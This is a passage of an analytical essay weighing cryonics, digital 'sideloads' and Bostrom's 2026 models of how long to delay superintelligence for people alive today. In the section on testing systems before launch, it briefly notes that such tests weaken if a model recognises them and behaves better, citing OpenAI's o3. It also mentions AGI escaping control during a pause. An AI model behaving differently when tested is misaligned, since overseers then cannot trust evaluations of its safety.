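| Proposal | AI it needs | Could it continue if general AI were delayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing combinations of anti-aging drugs | Narrow | Yes |
| Finding biomarkers of aging | Narrow | Yes |
| Designing proteins and gene therapies | Narrow, sometimes adapted from general models | Yes, with controls on dangerous biology |
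| Personal AI physicians | General | In roughly today's form |
| Artificial scientists | General, more capable than today's | Only partly |
| Nanomachines, mind uploading and merging with AI | Superintelligence, or something close to it | No |

The proposals that could safely continue have the smallest promised benefits. For an immortalist of Batin's age, excellent narrow tools might raise the chance of living to see a cure without AGI from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. In the earlier example, safe AGI by 2040 would raise it to 50 per cent.

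## Cryonics and digital records as insurance against waiting

Better drugs help only people who live long enough to get them. In his 2019 strategy for personal immortality, Turchin also plans for people who die first. If a future AI could bring some of them back, people who died during a delay would still have a chance of a long life. Older people would then have less to lose by waiting longer for AI to become safe.

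### How a chance of revival changes the waiting rule

The rule for a one-year wait counted everyone who died during the year as lost. Suppose instead that a dead person has a probability r of revival once safe AI exists. The chance of being lost through death during the year falls from m to m(1 − r), and waiting helps if:

(1 − m(1 − r))(1 − e)(1 − p1) > 1 − p0

As before, p0 is the AI risk today, p1 is the AI risk after the wait, and e is the chance of some other catastrophe during the year.

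The 80-year-old has a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year. If AI risk today is 20 per cent and the risk of other catastrophes is 0.2 per cent, waiting without a backup is worthwhile only if it cuts AI risk by more than about 5.3 percentage points. With a backup and an r of 30 per cent, the 6 per cent falls to 4.2. Multiplying 0.958 by 0.998 gives about 0.956, and 0.8 divided by that is 0.837. Waiting is then worthwhile if AI risk falls below about 16.3 per cent, a cut of 3.7 points.

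The 30 per cent is only an illustration. Other values give these thresholds, in percentage points:

| Age | No backup | 10% chance of revival | 30% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 1.4 |

A backup hardly matters at 40, because so few people of that age die in a year. At 90 it matters a great deal.

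Longer delays require a much better backup. Someone aged 80 in 2030 has a little over a one-in-three chance of living to 2040. Even if a ten-year wait eliminated AI risk, they would need a revival chance of roughly 70 per cent to gain from it. Batin has about a 10 per cent chance of dying in those ten years. With a 30 per cent chance of revival, he would gain from the wait if AI risk fell below about 12 per cent. Without that chance, the risk would have to fall to a little under 10 per cent.

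Nobody has measured r, but there are some estimates. Turchin puts the chance that cryonics will work for a given person at around 10 per cent. The Cryonics Society reports two surveys cited by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston. Neuroscientists gave a median 40 per cent chance that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median 25 per cent chance of eventual revival.

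None of these figures exactly matches r in the rule. Turchin's 10 per cent presumably allows for everything that could go wrong, including an AI catastrophe. If that has a 20 per cent chance, his estimate rises to 12.5 per cent once safe AI exists. The doctors' 25 per cent assumed good preservation, which many people will not get because they die suddenly or far from help. If half of all clients got it and the rest had no chance, the doctors' figure would fall to 12.5 per cent. With r at 12.5 per cent, the 80-year-old's threshold is about 4.6 points, so on present estimates a backup makes only a modest difference.

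### Turchin's four plans

Turchin borrowed the structure of his strategy from nuclear power stations, where emergency shutdown rods, a containment building and an exclusion zone each limit the harm if the previous protection fails. His plans take effect in order, but people have to prepare them all at the same time, since they must sign a cryonics contract before they die.

Plan A is to stay alive. Turchin thinks the methods available in 2019, such as exercise, check-ups and a few old drugs, could add 10 to 20 years at most, so the plan works only if much stronger treatments arrive before that slightly longer life ends. He assumed a 90 per cent chance of radical life extension by 2100 if no catastrophe intervened. This estimate left out the possibility of superintelligence by 2030 or 2050, which could bring radical life extension sooner. Under the plan, AI would manage complex treatments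 and eventually run people's minds on computers.

Plan B is cryonics. It works only if the brain's structure holds a person's memories and character, cooling preserves enough of that structure, and somebody keeps the brain cold for as long as necessary. Future AI and nanotechnology would then have to repair the brain or read it. Turchin argues that after a person's heart stops, a doctor may consider them dead while the information in their brain is still intact.

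Plan C, digital immortality, means collecting data from which a superintelligence could build a model of the person. Turchin wants facts that are unique to the person, connected with what they value, and useful for predicting what they would do. This rules out having two legs, which is not unique, and a bank card's PIN, which is unconnected with what the person values. Turchin worries that even a friendly AI, if it acted on humanity's combined wishes, might not reconstruct the dead unless enough people had asked for it. This is the cheapest plan, and an old person with no money could start on it with a pen and paper.

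Plan D consists of unlikely hopes that require no preparation. The main one, often called quantum immortality, supposes that the universe is so large, or branches so often, that some copy of a person survives every danger. It needs no AI, but it works only if those copies exist and a copy's survival counts as the person's survival. Turchin finds it unattractive because the surviving copy would probably be extremely old, very ill and barely conscious, and in most branches the person's family would still lose them. He thinks cryonics would improve the odds, since the branches in which somebody revives him should far outnumber those in which he stays alive to an extreme age.

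Other versions of Plan D do depend on advanced AI. In one, Turchin proposes resurrecting the dead by simulating human history, with random data filling the gaps in the record. In another, aliens might find the ruins of an extinct humanity and revive people with their own AI. In a third, the world may already be a simulation, run on a computer that can restore anyone who dies in it.

Turchin writes that all survival plans ultimately depend on friendly AI. That is true of plans B (cryonics) and C (digital immortality), and of plan A (fighting aging) if it is to bring indefinite survival, but not of quantum immortality or rescue by aliens. He also assumes from the start that people do everything necessary to prevent global catastrophes, so the strategy is designed for someone who dies too early in a world that turns out well.

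### KrioRus

Russia's immortalists have practised cryonics, their Plan B, for two decades through the company KrioRus. When a reporter visited for Radio Liberty's *Unholy Relics* (2017), KrioRus held just over 50 people and about two dozen pets in an unheated metal hangar in Sergiev Posad, a centre of Orthodox pilgrimage. Its turnover was about $250,000 a year. Igor Artyukhov, the company's science director, counted 109 people in Russian cryonics centres by October 2026, 566 in the United States and 740 worldwide (RIA Novosti, *Россия занимает второе место в мире по числу крионированных пациентов*, 2026).

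Valeria Pride, who runs the company, explains the procedure in ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*. Staff can start only after a declaration of death, because freezing a living person would count as euthanasia, which Russia bans. They cool the body with ice while surgeons replace the blood with protective solutions over four to 14 hours. The solutions are meant to turn solid without forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells. The body then cools to −196°C over ten days. Up to ten people share a vessel of liquid nitrogen, hanging head down so that their brains stay cold longest if the level drops. The vessels need no electricity, but, as Bernstein pointed out, somebody has to replace the nitrogen that evaporates.

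Preserving a brain costs 1.8 million roubles, and preserving a whole body costs 3.8 million. In 2020, preserving a brain cost Russians $15,000, or about 20 months of average pay based on figures in The Moscow Times (2020). Pride told ForkLog that this fee will not cover revival, and that the company is building a fund for it from clients' bequests.

So far the worst threat to the patients has come from the company's owners. Pride and Medvedev, who were once married, fell out over control of KrioRus, and in September 2021 police stopped trucks carrying frozen remains away from the storage site. Protos' *Ex-boss of Russian cryonics firm behind $14M ICO allegedly flees* reports that Medvedev said on Russian television that Pride had left with somebody's brain. Each side claimed that the law supported it. A LessWrong contributor whose mother's brain Pride had moved earlier wrote that cryonics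 organisations were too fragile and that they now placed their own hopes in digital immortality. Pride says that such a conflict cannot recur because she is now the sole owner. She also plans to turn the company into a trust, but until she does, the patients depend heavily on her.

Such failures reduce r. If a storage company has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, a 30 per cent chance of revival falls to about 18 per cent over 50 years. The early American record was far worse. Nearly all the people frozen before 1973 later thawed, often after relatives stopped paying. The two main American organisations have lasted since the 1970s.

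People who are already frozen have less reason to hurry because they no longer age. Waiting exposes them only to the risk of a storage failure or a catastrophe. If the risk of storage failure is 1 per cent a year, a one-year delay is in their interest if it cuts AI risk by about one percentage point. That is less than a fifth of the reduction needed to justify the same delay for a living 80-year-old without a backup.

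### Turchin's sideload

Turchin has also started on Plan C. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew 2024) describes a way to imitate a person with an ordinary language model and a very long prompt. The person writes down facts about themselves, questions the program, and corrects it when an answer is false or sounds wrong. This requires no brain scan and no training of a new model. The word "sideload" comes from a novel by Greg Egan in which a dying father builds a model of himself to help raise his son.

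The prompt for Turchin's own sideload begins with about 30 general rules on how to play a character, including instructions to produce thoughts and actions as well as speech. Turchin writes in *minduploading* that the prompt then includes more than 400 rules describing his traits and most important memories, along with poems, abstracts of his papers, chat logs and a sample of his stream of thought. A separate file holds 15 years of diaries.

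Turchin estimates that the sideload gets 70 per cent of facts right but captures only 20 per cent of what he calls the "vibe", his style and personality. These scores are rough, since he judged most answers himself and showed samples to only two friends. The sideload produces almost no original ideas, and when he asked it for interesting tweets, most were banal. It also portrayed him as cruder and more aggressive than he is, which he blames on the model's stereotypes about men of his age and nationality. He reckons he has written down about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages his memory could fill.

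The latest sideload, from February 2026, is of Igor Kiriluk, the Moscow organiser who died in 2022 and whose brain is at KrioRus. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk*, a post evidently by Turchin, describes how he built it from about 4,000 pages of private messages, scientific papers and memories that Kiriluk's mother supplied. Unlike the earlier chatbots, it keeps a record of every conversation and starts itself every half hour to plan what to do next. It is set in a virtual garden with a cat that his mother asked for.

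A close friend found that the program reproduced Kiriluk's slang, style and interests very accurately, and Pride told ForkLog that she recognised him at once. Others reacted badly. The program often forgets things, keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation and needs correcting by hand every day. The friends who praised it knew they were talking to a program and very much wanted it to be him, and nobody has tested whether they could tell its messages from his real ones. Turchin and Sitelew cite such a test for the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ordinary readers could not distinguish a model's answers from his, but experts on his work did better than chance.

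Digital records can disappear as well. Turchin and Sitelew list 25 sideload-like projects. Nineteen were closed to outsiders, and 12 of those had already vanished or seemed likely to vanish when their creators died. All six open projects survived, at least as data. Turchin has put his own files online for anyone to copy.

### Whether the revived person would be the same person

A backup helps a selfish immortalist only if the person who wakes up is the one who died. Turchin concedes that his sideload "is not me", and he and Sitelew rank sideloading second to last among all routes to immortality at preserving identity, ahead of only cloning. They hope a later superintelligence will solve this problem, and they compare becoming a sideload to growing up, since an adult has also forgotten most of childhood.

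The comparison is weak because a child becomes an adult, whereas Turchin's sideload has existed alongside him since 2024. He experiences nothing that it does, and his death would not turn him into it. Someone who thinks identity consists entirely of memory and character can reply that a sufficiently accurate copy would be him, and that present copies are just not accurate enough. Anyone who gives that view an even chance of being right should halve the r they assign to digital records.

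A sideload might also not be conscious. Pride calls the digital Kiriluk a full personality with emotions. A reader of the post objected that a language model can learn to describe pain without feeling any, just as a novelist can write about a character's grief without grieving. The post's author agreed that today's sideloads lack human experience and that their reports of emotion are not evidence that they feel it.

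Cryonics keeps the original brain, so it avoids these difficulties if machines repair that brain and restart it. But Turchin expects plans A, B and C all to end with the mind running on a computer. If uploading only makes a copy, cryonics that ends in uploading is no better than a sideload.

### What freezing may destroy

*Россия — вторая в мире по количеству криосохраненных тел после США* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) reports that Artyukhov himself thinks damage to nerve cells may begin before death, and that restoring the brain and preserving the personality will be the hardest task. Delay is a further difficulty. According to *Igor Kiriluk (1974-2022)* (2022), Kiriluk's friends were still arranging his preservation on the day his body was found at home, so his brain had probably been warm for some time.

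The best evidence for cryonics comes from small animals and organs. Worms have kept a learned memory after storage in liquid nitrogen, and researchers have frozen, thawed and successfully used a rat's kidney. Nobody has done this with a mammal's whole brain. The philosopher of science Alexei Grinbaum told Radio Liberty that transhumanists are wrong to think they can predict the technology of the next 50 or 100 years. In the same report, Medvedev admitted that scientists had largely given up on the tiny repair robots his clients are counting on.

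Immortalists can answer that superintelligence would build the robots. Anyone who expects it to rejuvenate an 80-year-old should also expect it to be very good at repairing frozen tissue. But it could not restore a memory if no trace of it remained. Digital records might fill some of the gaps, and Turchin and Sitelew suggest using a sideload to check a revived person's memories. Kiriluk is one of the few people with both kinds of backup.

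### What the insurance leaves out

In the waiting rule, r reduces only the loss from dying during the delay. It doesn't change p0, p1 or e, because extinction would also end any hope of revival. Even if revival were certain, a year's wait would still have to meet the 0.16-point threshold set by other catastrophes. Some of these would be worse for cryonics patients than for the living. For example, a war that interrupted nitrogen deliveries for a few months might thaw every patient even if most of the population survived.

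Records could even make a bad outcome worse. Turchin and Sitelew mention people who destroy all data about themselves because they fear that a hostile AI will use it to recreate and torture them. Turchin and Sitelew doubt that this would help, since such an AI could build a rougher model without the data.

### Who has argued that backups justify waiting

Zeleznikow-Johnston draws the conclusion openly in his essay "Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction". According to the Cryonics Society's summary, he argues that if dying people had a plausible bridge to future medicine, society would feel less pressure to rush dangerous AI in search of cures.

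The case for waiting follows from Turchin's plans, but he does not state it in his chapters on cryonics and digital immortality. He treats both as protection for the individual there and does not mention the pace of AI. In the 2019 strategy, he names three ways to speed up progress: superhuman AI, large sums of money and wartime urgency. He calls the pursuit of superhuman AI dangerous and prefers the money. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom sets aside "arcane considerations" and does not model brain preservation.

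In a forum debate about delaying AI, one participant objected that he cared about billions of people and could not persuade them all to sign up for cryonics, and that those who did would still grow old and sick first. Only 740 people are in storage, about as many as die worldwide every six minutes. At KrioRus's 2020 price, preserving the brains of all 62 million people who die each year would cost about $930 billion a year. That is under 1 per cent of the world's output, but the necessary staff and storage do not exist. An 80-year-old with a cryonics contract can accept a slightly riskier delay than a neighbour without one, but a government choosing a delay for everyone would have to set r close to zero.

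## How much risk people alive today should accept

Few people have a cryonics contract, so almost everyone has to weigh the risk of dying of age or illness while developers make AI safer against the risk of dying because AI came too early. Bostrom gave this choice its fullest formal treatment in a working paper released early in 2026. The paper is not about the Russian immortalists, and he cites neither Batin nor Turchin, but he starts from the same dilemma.

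### Speed and safety in 2003

The foundation cited an older paper by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He observed that the reachable universe could support an enormous number of happy lives, so each year's delay in settling it means a vast number of lives are never lived. He still argued for putting safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of some decades wastes a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

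That calculation takes an impersonal view, on which a happy life counts the same whether or not the person who would live it already exists. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those already alive. Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who hold this view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion. They still have reason to fear extinction, since it would kill everyone alive, but they don't count people who don't yet exist. Speed matters to them as well as safety, because people alive today can have very long lives only if the technology arrives before they die.

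Turchin defends his concern for the far future by appealing to his own survival, which puts him closer to the person-affecting view. The 2003 argument for putting safety first is much weaker on that view.

Even when he was advocating delay, Bostrom also saw reasons to hurry. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he concluded that the total risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangerous technologies. Batin and Turchin make a similar argument for hurrying towards a "supercivilisation".

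### The break-even risk

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, they have 1,400, the figure for someone whose annual risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

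x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 20 per cent, the average person could expect 1,120 years. Even at 90 per cent, they could expect 140, more than three times the years they have left now. The threshold hardly depends on age. It is about 96 per cent for someone with 60 years left and over 99 per cent for someone with nine, because both figures are small compared with 1,400 years.

Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after superintelligence, and m0 and m1 are the annual hazards, the condition becomes:

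x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence improves medicine only enough to add 20 years, so that people have 60 left and still age, the break-even risk falls to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years are twice as good.

The 1,400 years are an assumption of Bostrom's model, not a finding. International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) presented 1,200 to 1,400 years as something advanced AI could eventually achieve, though it called the estimate theoretical. Bostrom's paper works out what follows if superintelligence delivers such lifespans, but it contains no evidence that superintelligence would.

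Critics of AI development have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a heart patient's choice between having a dangerous operation and dying of the disease. He says the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" could equally be "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the model would produce the same result for a lottery that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life each. Most people would find that monstrous. The reader thought Bostrom's gamble was even worse, because the lottery would leave survivors who could have descendants.

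Bostrom answered that the model only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy. It does not account for how the years are distributed among people, and it gives the same value to the thousandth year of a life as to the fortieth. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are equal. That distinction helps with the lottery, but it is weaker when a company launches a system that it thinks will probably kill everyone. His better answer is that nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching.

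### Waiting while AI becomes safer

In the second model, people can postpone the launch while researchers work on safety. AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and meanwhile everyone faces a constant 2.5 per cent annual hazard, which gives an average of 40 more years. Bostrom calculates the delay that gives people alive today the most years on average:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
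|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays in the table come at high risk with slow or moderate progress. If researchers make AI safer very quickly, they soon finish most of the work. If they make almost no progress, people die while waiting and gain little from it. (For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom prints a delay of 14.3 years, but his own formula gives about 31.)

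The formula amounts to launching once AI risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Here r is the rate at which AI risk falls, about 0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year. With m0 at 0.025 and m1 at 0.0007, people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. This is essentially the one-year waiting rule applied continuously, except that it leaves out other catastrophes and counts the value of the ordinary years people live while they wait. If safety never improves, r is zero and the threshold returns to 97 per cent.

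Bostrom's constant hazard makes waiting look much more harmful than it is. It gives the average person a 2.5 per cent risk of dying each year, which is the risk of someone in their early seventies. At that rate, over 200 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die each year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75 per cent. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 years left, because in reality most people alive today will die several decades from now.

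If the formula uses the real death rate and AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time for people to launch is when the risk reaches about 6 per cent, instead of 18.6 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, reaching 6 per cent takes about 11 years, or about ten once the aging of today's population is included, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. So on Bostrom's own assumptions about the cure and safety research, people alive today would do best to wait around a decade.

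### Discounting, better lives and extra years

Bostrom then adds three features of how people might value a long life. First, they may care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth 32.6 present years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. Launching today is therefore better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 per cent.

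Second, life after superintelligence might be twice as good, which gives people a reason to want it sooner. Third, each extra year may be worth less than the one before. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying at once, although the average number of years is the same. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse the coin toss.

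The table adds these features one at a time, assuming AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The waits are Bostrom's, and the break-even risks follow from his assumptions.

| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk | Wait at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
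| And life twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits change by a few years, but the now-or-never threshold falls from a 97 per cent risk of death to between 44 and 72 per cent, making the 97 per cent figure the least robust in the paper. The waits vary more when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is zero in the simplest version, 29 years with discounting and 4.4 years with all three features.

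A committed immortalist would probably reject discounting future years. Someone who values a year of life in 2126 at a twentieth of a year in 2026 has little reason to want to live for a thousand years. Without discounting, quality of life matters less, because the number of years already determines the result.

### Priority to the worse off

Governments often give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer. Although populations in poor countries are younger, he finds that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

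Much depends on what counts as being badly off. Some people think the old are fortunate because they have already had many years. Bostrom gives a counterexample in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30, but there is a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time.

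A related view compares a person to a cup that is full after about seventy years. On this view, dying before then is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. If that were right, the old would gain little from superintelligence and the young could lose most of a normal life, so people should wait considerably longer for it. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because people spend them ill, lonely or dependent, and a cure would change that. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

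Immortalists reject the full-cup view by definition, but they could accept another objection to Bostrom's use of priority. He gives extra weight to people who would be worst off if nobody launched superintelligence. But if the launch kills everyone, the worst off are the children, who will have lived for only a few years. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up with the shortest life would want AI risk to be very low before anyone launched superintelligence.

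### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

In the models so far, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they can study the real system and use it in their research. In his model, AI risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and only 2 per cent from then on.

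With these numbers, a risk of 20 per cent drops to about 14 per cent in the first four months and to 10.5 per cent by the end of the following year. If AGI were available today, the best pause would last 1.3 years at a starting risk of either 20 or 50 per cent, because progress slows sharply after that. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, it would last 6.3 years.

Bostrom also considers a case in which people can choose how fast to reach AGI. Suppose it would normally take five years, during which AI risk would fall by 5 per cent a year from 20 per cent. The best plan is to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and deploy it 3.7 years before it would normally have arrived. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80 per cent, it is best to deploy AGI 2.2 years after it would normally have arrived.

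Fixing a launch date in advance is also worse than deciding as evidence comes in. In another version, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous one will usually fail repeatedly. If AGI is five years away and progress is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Such tests are less useful if a system can recognise them and behave better, as OpenAI's o3 sometimes did.

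The advice depends on two assumptions that Bostrom did not derive from data. The first is that safety research speeds up so much once AGI exists. Experience with current models supports the general idea, but nobody has measured rates like 70 and 25 per cent. The second is that people can keep AGI under control while they study it. An escape during the first four months would amount to a launch. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the same trade-offs would apply to a gradual launch.

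Companies would also have to be able to pause. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because no government has to enforce the pause and it ends when a competitor catches up. But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the leader has time for little more than Bostrom's first stage. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days after training. This would come at about the point where Bostrom recommends pausing, and would be somewhat shorter than Bostrom's first stage.

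Longer pauses would require government action, and Bostrom lists many ways such pauses could go badly. Work might move to the military or to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, and AI could then advance explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

This last danger is the main concern of wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever*, a LessWrong essay published in November. The author thinks that steadily improving computer chips and growing investment drive AI progress, and that a pause would frighten investors away and make progress hard to restart. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate extinction risk. But if chips kept improving, a collapse in investment would delay superintelligence by years or decades rather than prevent it. Such a delay would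 matter much more to a 70-year-old than to a 20-year-old.

### Future generations and people's children

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's 2026 paper accelerationist, meaning in favor of building advanced AI faster. He finds it strange that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, now counts only people alive today. Bostrom says openly that he has left the impersonal analysis for later and that the paper does not support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after publishing them, and he holds Bostrom responsible for which question he chose to answer first.

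Other critics objected that even people alive today want more than years of good life for themselves. They also want their children to have families and humanity to continue, these critics said. Bostrom does discuss love between relatives, but he thinks the wishes it creates roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake while a grandson might want superintelligence sooner for his grandmother's.

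The risks of death from aging and of extinction do not cancel out for people who have not been born. A person who dies of old age can leave children behind, but in an extinction the children die too. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes the same distinction in economic terms, arguing that people who are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but cannot hedge against extinction this way.

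Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, selfish people in Bostrom's simple timing model would wait about nine years, launch at a risk of 32 per cent and expect 774 years of life. One reader suggested considering what would happen if they were willing to give up a tenth of that expectancy for everyone who might come later. They could then wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk at launch to about 16 per cent, and still expect almost 700 years each.

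Bostrom replied to his critics that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complicated morality, but thinks its consequences are worth working out separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The example of the tenth supports the critic, because even the small weight it gives future generations doubles the delay.

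### How certain the cure is

Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would cure aging and that nothing else would. If there is some doubt about either, the break-even risk for launching now instead of never changes as follows, with 40 years for anyone who is not cured and 1,400 for anyone who is:

| Chance of a cure with safe superintelligence | Chance of a cure without it | Break-even risk |
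|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 0% | 94% |
| 10% | 0% | 77% |
| 1% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 40% | 19% |

Doubt about whether superintelligence would cure aging matters little unless it is extreme, because even a tenth of 1,400 years is far more than 40. The chance of a cure by other means matters much more. If ordinary medicine offers almost as good a chance of a cure, people should not accept even a 20 per cent risk of death to get superintelligence.

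Bostrom agrees that such medicine would be a reason to wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it could be much safer and most people alive today could still expect to be alive. In his staged model, with AGI available now and a risk of 50 per cent, curing aging first would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate.

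A reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely a cure for aging is without superintelligence. Bostrom answered, without giving numbers, that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. If AI short of superintelligence speeds it up, he sees that as another reason to pause late. He also said that present cryonics methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them. His assumption that there will be no cure without superintelligence is much more plausible for people aged 75 than for people aged 20.

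The models also leave out the possibility that people survive but live terrible lives. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and suggests that people could therefore tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment. That follows only if the survivors have lives worth living. Several readers objected that a tyrant with obedient AI could subject people to things worse than death.

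### Who agrees to the risk

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery, but a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a few companies would decide about superintelligence for eight billion people. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

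One answer is that people are confused about what is good for them and would choose differently if they understood the odds. Häggström calls this paternalism and says he cannot support it when it means accepting a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies.

On LessWrong, a defender of the paper argued that if a government forbids the AI research that would have cured someone's cancer, that person has not consented either. The defender compared such a ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. An opponent replied that failing to provide a cure is not the same as causing a disease, and that nobody has a right to the results of research that scientists have not yet done.

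A launch imposes more on people than a ban does, because it adds a new risk that nobody can refuse or escape, on top of the risks a ban would leave in place. The comparison with the surgeon works best when a safe cure exists and a government withholds it. As long as the cure might kill everyone, a majority that prefers to wait has a good claim to decide, although it should know that people will die because of its choice.

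### A conflict between age groups

A LessWrong contributor raised the same trade-off in a short essay about two years before Bostrom's paper, soon after Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The contributor wanted the world to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI arrived at the last moment that would still save the writer and those closest to them. They had searched for discussion of this idea and found none, and people at meetups reacted with suspicion or hostility when they raised it. They wondered whether many others secretly agreed.

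The contributor thought the view was incompatible with longtermism but close to how most people behave, since people care far more about their own families than about strangers in the distant future. People alive today will mostly survive superintelligence together or die together, so the conflict is between people with different amounts of time left rather than between everyone. A society that chose a date would be deciding who lived indefinitely and who died just before the cure, and it could not compensate those who died.

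Bostrom's timing formula shows how large the disagreement is. The figures below use the death rates for each age in a rich country, and assume an AI risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year:

| Age today | Best delay for that person | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14 years | 4–5% |
| 50 | 10 years | 7% |
| 60 | 5–6 years | 11% |
| 70 | 1.3 years | 17% |
| 80 | None | 20% |

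None of these people should wait until the last possible moment. A 40-year-old can expect to live about four more decades, but after 14 years of waiting, the chance of dying during another year outweighs the safety that year would add. The essay's formula is therefore too cautious even for a selfish person, and it also requires them to know when they will die.

People's preferences do not always match the table. One person who replied to the essay did not want their own life expectancy to affect the date at all, and thought most decent people would die to save their civilisation. Another argued that AGI was already so close that people could do more for their own survival by making it safer than by bringing it forward. Häggström is 58, so on a selfish calculation he would accept superintelligence in about six years, but he finds the case for rushing abhorrent.

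The essay expresses a fear that the cautious side would win too completely, since governments find it easier to impose restrictions than to lift them. Bostrom describes how that could happen even if everyone acts rationally. If the people in charge are always healthy and not yet old, they may prefer to wait a few decades. By then, younger people will have replaced them and may have their own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single company or an international body controls the date.

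## How others who want to defeat death have answered

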